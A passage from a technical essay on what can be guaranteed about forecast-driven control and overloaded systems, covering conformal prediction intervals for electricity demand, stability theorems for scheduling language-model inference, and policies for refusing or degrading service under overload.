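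Clustering also makes coverage harder to judge. Suppose an operator finds that only 88 per cent of a year's hours fell inside the intervals. If the errors were exchangeable, the standard error would be about 0.45 percentage points, and the shortfall would be clear evidence of a fault. But if all the errors in a day moved together, the year would contain only 365 independent values and the standard error would be about 2.2 points, so coverage of 88 per cent could easily occur by chance.

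Online methods adjust the interval as new errors arrive. A simple rule might widen it by 18 megawatts after each miss and narrow it by 2 megawatts after each success. These changes balance only when one hour in ten is a miss, so the long-run miss rate moves towards 10 per cent even if the data are not exchangeable. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) reports coverage close to its 90 per cent target for electricity demand in Ordos, China, using a more elaborate method of this type.

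Average coverage does not limit how long a run of misses can last. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), six methods produced intervals for 2,000 half-hours of demand in New South Wales. One had 93.3 per cent coverage and at most three misses in a row, while another had 92.7 per cent coverage and as many as seven. A two-hour reserve would cover the first method's longest run, which was an hour and a half, but not the second's, which was three and a half hours. A third method's average interval width was infinite, which gives an operator no usable limit.

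The misses can also all occur when they do the most harm. Intervals that missed the busiest hour of every day but covered the other 23 would have 95.8 per cent coverage and pass a 95 per cent test, yet the operator could be short of reserve every day. Real intervals can have a milder version of this fault. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that standard methods gave overconfident intervals for renewable output during peak hours.

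One remedy is to calibrate each hour of the day separately. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) does this for New York's day-ahead load forecasts. At 95 per cent coverage, the 5 p.m. interval could still miss the actual load on 18 days a year, and those could be the 18 hottest. Calibrating on hot days alone would address this, but such days are scarce. With 19 of them, the 95 per cent cutoff is the largest of the 19 errors, and with fewer than 19 the method can't give a finite interval.

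### Forecasts that change demand

Suppose a model correctly forecasts that demand will reach 20,000 megawatts if nobody intervenes. The operator responds by paying factories to cut their use by 800 megawatts, and the meters record 19,200. The forecast is scored as 800 megawatts too high, even though it was correct and useful. If retraining on this record lowers the next forecast to 19,200, the operator doesn't call on the factories, and demand reaches 20,000, which is 800 megawatts above the new forecast.

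An interval calibrated on these records therefore reflects both the forecaster's errors and the operator's response. If the operator changes the level at which factories must cut back, the old errors no longer apply, even if the weather and the model stay the same. More data of the same kind will not fix this. The operator has to record each intervention and estimate what demand would have been without it.

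### Several controllers on one plant

Other controllers can invalidate a proof in the same way. Suppose four controllers, each of which would stabilize the scalar plant on its own, all apply u = −0.7x without accounting for the others. The next state is (1.2 − 2.8)x = −1.6x, so together they overcorrect and the swings grow by 60 per cent at each step. Capping each controller's gain at 0.5 would keep the total below the limit of 2.2, but the designers could rely on that cap only if they knew there would be at most four controllers.

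*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at RAND, 2025) models a larger system, an electricity grid, as a game between generators and aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers. At each step, one randomly chosen generator or aggregator revises how much power it generates or buys. It usually picks an option that pays well but occasionally picks a poor one. Those with AI can choose from their whole range of options, while the others can make only small changes.

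The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each number of AI users. The best possible total welfare for the grid is near zero. With one or three AI users in each group, welfare rose steadily. With six or more, it rose faster, but more runs then fell towards around −4.5 million. A single bad choice from the full range could be too large for the next operators to correct. When the researchers restricted the AI users to small changes, the runs avoided the worst outcome but settled at about −970,000, well below the average of about −15,000 with very few unrestricted AI users.

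The researchers also gave AI users faster decisions, more reliable communication and a greater tendency to choose the best option, but these advantages did not cause such falls.

This is weak evidence about learned controllers, because the simulated operators do not contain any. "AI" in this test means a wider choice of actions, and the same falls occurred in the baseline game, where every operator had the full range of actions. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of the game they adapted, and their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. RAND's plain-language account says that operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves, but the working paper suggests that these operators steadied the grid because their own mistakes were small. The simulations do support limiting how far each operator can move at once, whether or not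 it uses a learned model.

### What to measure on a particular plant

An engineer can find out which assumptions hold on a given plant by measuring:

- The difference between the predicted and actual next state, recorded at every step and under every operating condition. The largest difference is the one to compare with the bound in the proof.
- The error and delay of each sensor, compared with an independent instrument under the conditions in which the guard would have to act.
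- How well the fallback recovers the real plant from states near the switching boundary. Jäger and colleagues' robot passed this test in simulation and failed it on the road.
- Forecast coverage during peak hours alone, along with the size of each miss and the longest run of misses. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates over-coverage and under-coverage separately, so that wide intervals at night cannot hide narrow ones at the peak.
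- New requests and retries, counted separately, with a record of every action that the operator or controller took because of a forecast.
- The response of the whole plant to a small, deliberate disturbance while all its controllers are running.
- The time from the start of a fault to the alarm, compared with the time until the fallback can no longer recover. If the alarm takes longer, the monitor can help engineers correct the certificate afterwards, but it can't protect the plant from that fault.

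## What can be guaranteed under overload

When requests arrive faster than a system can serve them, no controller can keep every promise its operator has made, so a guarantee for overload has to include a rule for who gets refused. The operator also has to know where overload begins, which depends on a forecast for servers that run large language models.

### A limit that depends on answer lengths

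Each new token in a language model's answer depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the server stores some intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache. The cache takes up more memory as the answer grows, and the server frees the space only when the answer is complete.

Suppose a prompt has l tokens and its answer has o. While the server writes the jth token of the answer, the request takes up l + j tokens of memory. Over the whole answer this adds up to

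(l + 1) + (l + 2) + … + (l + o) = lo + (o + o²)/2.

*Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (Dong and Cao, 2026) uses this total as the request's workload. One unit is one token held in memory for one step. A server with room for M tokens supplies at most M units per step.

With 500-token prompts, 200-token answers and memory for 600,000 tokens, each request needs 100,000 + 20,100 = 120,100 units, so the limit is about 5.0 requests per step. If a model forecasts 150-token answers, the workload appears to be 86,325 units per request and the limit 6.95 requests per step. An operator who admits that many puts the server at 139 per cent of capacity, although the forecast was only 25 per cent too low.

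Even a correct average length can mislead, because the workload grows with the square of the answer's length. If 95 per cent of answers have 100 tokens and the rest have 2,100, the average length is still 200 tokens, but the average workload rises to 215,100 units and the server can carry only 2.8 requests per step.

Real answer lengths have this kind of distribution. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) finds them heavy-tailed, meaning very long answers are rare but common enough to matter. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) reports the same tendency among repeated answers to a single prompt. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) ran the same prompts 20 times each on two models, and the lengths varied widely in conversation, coding and reasoning tasks. The models choose tokens partly at random, so a better forecaster can't remove this variation.

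According to *MAPS* (2026), underestimates are far more harmful than overestimates because they can make queues grow and force the server to interrupt requests. However, an operator needs only the average workload over all traffic to find the capacity limit, and past records can supply that average as long as the traffic stays the same.

### Theorems on either side of the limit

Dong and Cao prove that no scheduling algorithm can keep the backlog finite if the average workload arriving per step exceeds M. The server supplies at most MT units in T steps, so the unfinished work grows in proportion to time.

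Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, prove the same result. They also prove that the backlog stays finite if the server admits new requests whenever memory allows and the arrival rate is below (1 − δ) times the limit, where δ is the size of the largest possible request divided by M. In the example, the largest request takes 700 tokens, so δ is about 0.1 per cent and the guarantee holds up to about 99.9 per cent of the limit.

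The proof defines V as the total workload remaining across all unfinished requests. When the backlog is long, the server can keep at least M(1 − δ) tokens of memory in use, so it removes at least that much from V at every step. If arrivals add less than this on average, the drift is negative and the Foster–Lyapunov theorem applies. The workload formula also counts the memory a prompt occupies while the server reads it in chunks. With chunks of 100 tokens, counting this memory lowers the limit in the example by about 1 per cent.

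Nie and colleagues compared the predicted limit with the rate that real graphics processors (GPUs) achieved on an eight-billion-parameter model.

| Workload | Measured requests per second | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers of similar length | 3.39 | 3.26 | 3.7% |
| Prompts twice as long as answers | 3.65 | 3.96 | 8.4% |
| Answers twice as long as prompts | 2.97 | 2.90 | 2.3% |
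| Change of workload halfway through | 3.14 | 3.39 | 7.9% |
| Questions about long documents | 0.61 | 0.56 | 8.0% |
| Similar lengths, eight GPUs | 26.7 | 25.8 | 3.4% |

The errors go in both directions, and overestimating the limit is the dangerous one. In the second row, an operator who loaded the GPU to 95 per cent of the predicted limit would have sent it 3.76 requests a second, more than it could complete. A target of 90 per cent, which Nie and colleagues use as an example, would have been just low enough. The researchers set the answer lengths themselves or estimated them from a sample of the same data, so the tests support the formula but don't show that an operator can forecast its inputs.

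### Limiting how fast requests start

The stability theorem also assumes that the server can instantly move a request's cache to ordinary memory when the GPU's memory is full. Some servers instead discard the cache and restart the request. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* proves that, when all requests have the same length, a server that discards caches and admits whatever requests currently fit will almost always settle into a cycle in which requests grow and finish together.

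In the example, memory holds 857 requests at their full size of 700 tokens. If they all start together and finish 200 steps later, the server completes 4.3 requests per step instead of 5.0. The loss in throughput approaches 50 per cent as answers become long relative to prompts. In simulations with random arrivals, the backlog began to grow when requests arrived at close to the lower rate, below the server's nominal capacity.

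Mixing answer lengths prevents the cycle only if completions do not keep resynchronizing. For two answer lengths and very long prompts, the paper proves that smooth operation is stable exactly when the lengths have no common divisor above 1. Lengths of 200 and 301 tokens meet this condition, but 200 and 300 do not. Operators can't control answer lengths to the exact token, so the cap on new requests described earlier is a more practical remedy.

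Dong and Cao prove guarantees for such a limit when answer lengths are known. Their algorithm groups requests into classes by length and starts at most b requests from each class per step, where b is a whole number above that class's arrival rate. Even if every class starts b requests at every step, memory use never exceeds the sum, over all classes, of b times the workload of one request. If this sum is below M, the server never runs out of memory. Each queue also has negative drift, because more requests can start per step than arrive on average.

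Requiring b to be a whole number can waste capacity. In the example, b = 5 would need 600,500 tokens, just over the available memory, so b has to be 4. The guarantee then covers only arrival rates below 4, which is 80 per cent of the limit. Allowing four and five starts in alternate steps would raise the covered rate to 4.5 and still fit in memory.

If answer lengths are unknown, the algorithm still limits starts, and when memory overflows it evicts the most recently started requests, which have the least work to lose. Suppose the average workload it starts per step is at most (1 − ε)M. Then the expected number of overflows in T steps is below

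T · exp(−ε²M² / (2(A² + A)C³)),

where A is the largest number of requests that can start in one step and C is the longest permitted prompt or answer.

This bound can be very weak. With 10 per cent of memory to spare, A = 5 and C = 500, it allows an overflow in 62 per cent of steps. With ten times the memory and ten times as many starts, the figure falls only to 57 per cent. Actual overflows may be much rarer, but an operator would have to measure them to find out. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the queue of waiting requests stays finite.

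In Dong and Cao's main simulation, five requests of each of three types arrived per step, which was 123 per cent of capacity, and the algorithm started at most four of each. It had lower delays and higher throughput than the alternatives, including the A_min scheduler described earlier, but its queue inevitably grew by about three requests per step. The simulation is evidence that limiting how many requests start at each step makes good use of an overloaded server. The advantage was smaller in a test on 50,000 real conversations.

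### Spare capacity for learning

These limits assume that one scheduler decides when work starts. When each queue learns where to send its own work, the system needs spare capacity. *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (Palma Foster and Tardos, 2026) calculates how much is needed when queues share servers that each have room for one packet. As in Gaitonde and Tardos's model, every queue uses a no-regret algorithm, which does about as well on average as always using the best single server.

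Let λmax be the highest arrival rate at any one queue, and let Σλ and Σμ be the total arrival and service rates. The queues stay finite if

Σλ < (1 − λmax)Σμ.

Capacity therefore has to exceed arrivals by a factor of 1/(1 − λmax), and for every λmax some systems need the full factor. Ten queues that each receive a packet in half of the time slots receive an average of 5 packets per slot in total and need a capacity of 10. If 100 queues share the same traffic equally, a capacity of about 5.3 is enough.

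To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose the least busy server is full for a fraction f of the time. A queue that always sent its packets there would succeed in the other 1 − f of slots, so a no-regret learner with a long queue must do about as well. If 1 − f is above λmax, the longest queue shrinks. Otherwise, every server is full at least 1 − λmax of the time, and the servers together clear packets faster than they arrive. The proof combines the longest queue and the total backlog in one Lyapunov function.

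A single queue can need the full factor. Suppose it can send packets to 100 servers that each complete a packet in 1 per cent of slots, for a total capacity of one packet per slot. A no-regret learner may clear only 0.50 packets per slot, because it often picks a server that is still busy. If the queue can't observe which servers are free, the best policy is to try them in rotation, which clears 0.63 packets per slot.

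The queues need much of the extra capacity because they don't coordinate. Palma Foster and Tardos cite a cooperative learning algorithm that needs no spare capacity in a related model, because the queues synchronise their choices. Their own factor is for the worst case, so a particular system may need less.

### Whom to refuse

Tsai tested the guard's reservation for protected requests by raising it above the server's capacity. The server still absorbed the excess at a load of 1.04, but at 1.19 about 69 per cent of protected requests missed their deadlines.

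At the higher load, the delay grew by about 190 milliseconds for every second of running, so requests that could wait one second would start to miss their deadlines after about five seconds. At a load of 1.04, this would take 25 seconds, so a guard that passed a short test could still fail a longer one. Shortening the deadline from 1.2 to 0.4 seconds raised the share of requests that missed it from 70 to 99 per cent. An operator therefore has to keep total reservations below measured capacity, which may mean turning away customers before they sign a contract.

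For unreserved traffic, making everyone wait can be worse than refusing some requests. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) compares several policies for an overloaded language-model service. A mild policy postponed requests of every class and rejected none, but the useful work completed fell sharply because the overload moved into the queue. A policy that rejected mainly the longest requests never rejected a short one. A harsher policy that treated all classes alike also completed more useful work than the mild one, but it rejected more requests of every class except the short ones.

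Serving the most urgent request first has a similar problem. *Cascade* (2026) explains that the request with the least time to spare is usually the longest, so an overloaded server works on long requests while short ones expire. Suppose one request needs ten seconds of work, ten others need one second each, and all are due in ten seconds. Starting with the long request completes one on time, while starting with the short ones completes ten. But serving short requests first always fails customers with long ones, so the operator should warn them.

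A server can also drop requests that are already certain to be late. Tsai's guard drops a request only if the current time plus the shortest possible service time is past the deadline. If the estimate of that service time is too low, the server runs some requests that will be late. If it is too high, the guard drops requests that could have finished on time. For memory, an estimate that is too low is the dangerous one. An operator who uses the same length forecast for both decisions therefore needs a low estimate for dropping requests and a high estimate for memory.

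### Lower quality for everyone

An operator can also avoid many refusals by giving every user a version of the service that uses less computation, which engineers call graceful degradation. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft does this in its search engine, Bing. Every two minutes, a controller chooses one of six states for the whole product, from full service to the most reduced. Each state sets what every participating service does, such as how many documents it evaluates or how old its cached results may be. Engineers test each state on a small share of users before the controller can choose it. The most reduced state cuts calls to one ranking model by about 29 per cent.

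Before HiLO, each service protected only itself. In one incident, a spike of less than ten minutes overloaded a model server that several services shared. The server reduced its own work and stayed up, but the other services kept calling it. Bing's relevance score fell by 1.11 points, and its results took more than four hours to become consistent again. In January 2026, HiLO handled nine surges of up to 2.38 times the normal peak. The largest fall in relevance was 0.425 points, within the limit of 0.5, and availability stayed above 99.95 per cent.

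These are Microsoft's own measurements. Bing has spare capacity at its normal peak, so a surge of 2.38 times that peak means a load below 2.38. Bing met its target limit of 0.5 points, but there is no proof that it always will. The relevance score also does not capture everything users lose. In the mildest reduced state, the rate of very fresh results fell by about 11 per cent, and mobile users reworded their searches 3.5 per cent more often.

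Degradation can also hide a lasting capacity shortage. In one case, a model with too little capacity caused daily degradation for more than two weeks, but the problem looked minor because quality stayed within its limits. Microsoft now tracks how often, how deeply and for how long the product is degraded. In another case, traffic from a closed data centre exposed a shortage elsewhere, and HiLO switched back and forth between states for hours until engineers added capacity.

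HiLO's controller follows fixed rules, and Risvik and colleagues list learned control as future work. If a learned controller replaced it, it could choose only among tested states, which limits the harm from a bad choice. It could still stay at full service for too long, but each service also applies its own stricter limit when necessary. If the most reduced state is not enough, the services have to refuse requests.

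### When refusal is safe

Refusing a request does little harm if the work can wait. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that sends social-media posts and live video to language models for analysis. No user is waiting for the result, so a refused request goes back to a queue.

Each server refuses requests above a fixed number, and every 15 seconds the dispatcher adjusts its sending rate according to the share refused, without forecasting answer lengths. It raises the rate by 3 per cent if that share is at most 2 per cent. It cuts the rate by 1 per cent if the share is higher but no more than half, and by more if the share exceeds half. In a test without request limits, the servers stayed busy but completed no requests in time. In production, one workload needed 43 per cent fewer GPUs than under the previous system, which sent requests at a fixed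 rate.

The delays fell on low-priority work. Over one month, the two lowest-priority groups in that workload met their time targets for only 69 to 83 per cent of items. The dispatcher would also take about 13 minutes to adjust to a 40 per cent loss of capacity, which is slow but acceptable for a queue of posts.

An emergency call centre can't treat its callers this way. Suppose its staff can answer 60 calls an hour and 90 arrive, nine of them life-threatening. A model that recognises 95 per cent of the life-threatening calls would still send one to the back of the line about every two hours. Reserving staff for urgent calls doesn't help callers the model has misclassified. Callers who get no answer will also redial, which adds to the load. The centre needs somewhere to send the excess calls, such as a neighbouring centre with spare staff.

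If a power grid is short of supply for long enough, the falling frequency makes generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid can fail. To prevent this, automatic relays are designed to cut off blocks of customers when the frequency drops below preset levels. This keeps the grid running, but some of those customers may depend on electrical medical equipment.

A forecast error can make the cut too small. Suppose the grid is 1,000 megawatts short, and the plan is to cut off 20 districts that are each expected to draw 50 megawatts. If rooftop solar panels are supplying a fifth of each district's demand, each disconnection removes only 40 megawatts of load from the grid, or 800 in total, and the frequency keeps falling. A learned model could help choose the districts in advance, but the relays must be able to keep disconnecting districts until the frequency recovers, whatever the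 forecast was.

### Testing a claim of overload safety

A test of an overload guarantee has to run above capacity for longer than about s/(ρ − 1) seconds, where ρ is the load as a multiple of capacity and s is how many seconds a request can wait. The queueing delay reaches s at about that point, so a system with no guarantee can pass a shorter test.

The surge should also be as sudden as a real one. In Bing's planned tests, engineers slowly raised traffic to about twice the normal peak at two data centres, and HiLO kept relevance from falling. Real surges lowered relevance by up to 0.425 points, and Risvik and colleagues consider them more representative. Testers should also cut capacity while demand stays constant, and make answers longer without retraining the forecaster. A gate that depends on the forecast will then admit too much, while one that responds to measured memory or refusals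 should not.

The results should count refused requests as well as late ones, and report requests within the reservation separately. In Tsai's test with bursty traffic, all requests within the reservation finished on time with the guard. Without the guard, the server refused no requests, but at most 13 per cent of those within the reservation finished on time.

Testers also need to let demand return to normal while clients are still retrying. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* examines which queue sizes, arrival and service rates, and retry policies allow a failure to outlast its cause, and whether engineers can predict the recovery time. It aims to use mathematical models to answer these questions much faster than load tests would allow. Until such models cover a given system, its operator has to measure recovery directly. The system fails the test if engineers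 have to restart the servers after a ten-minute surge, even if every protected request met its deadline during it.
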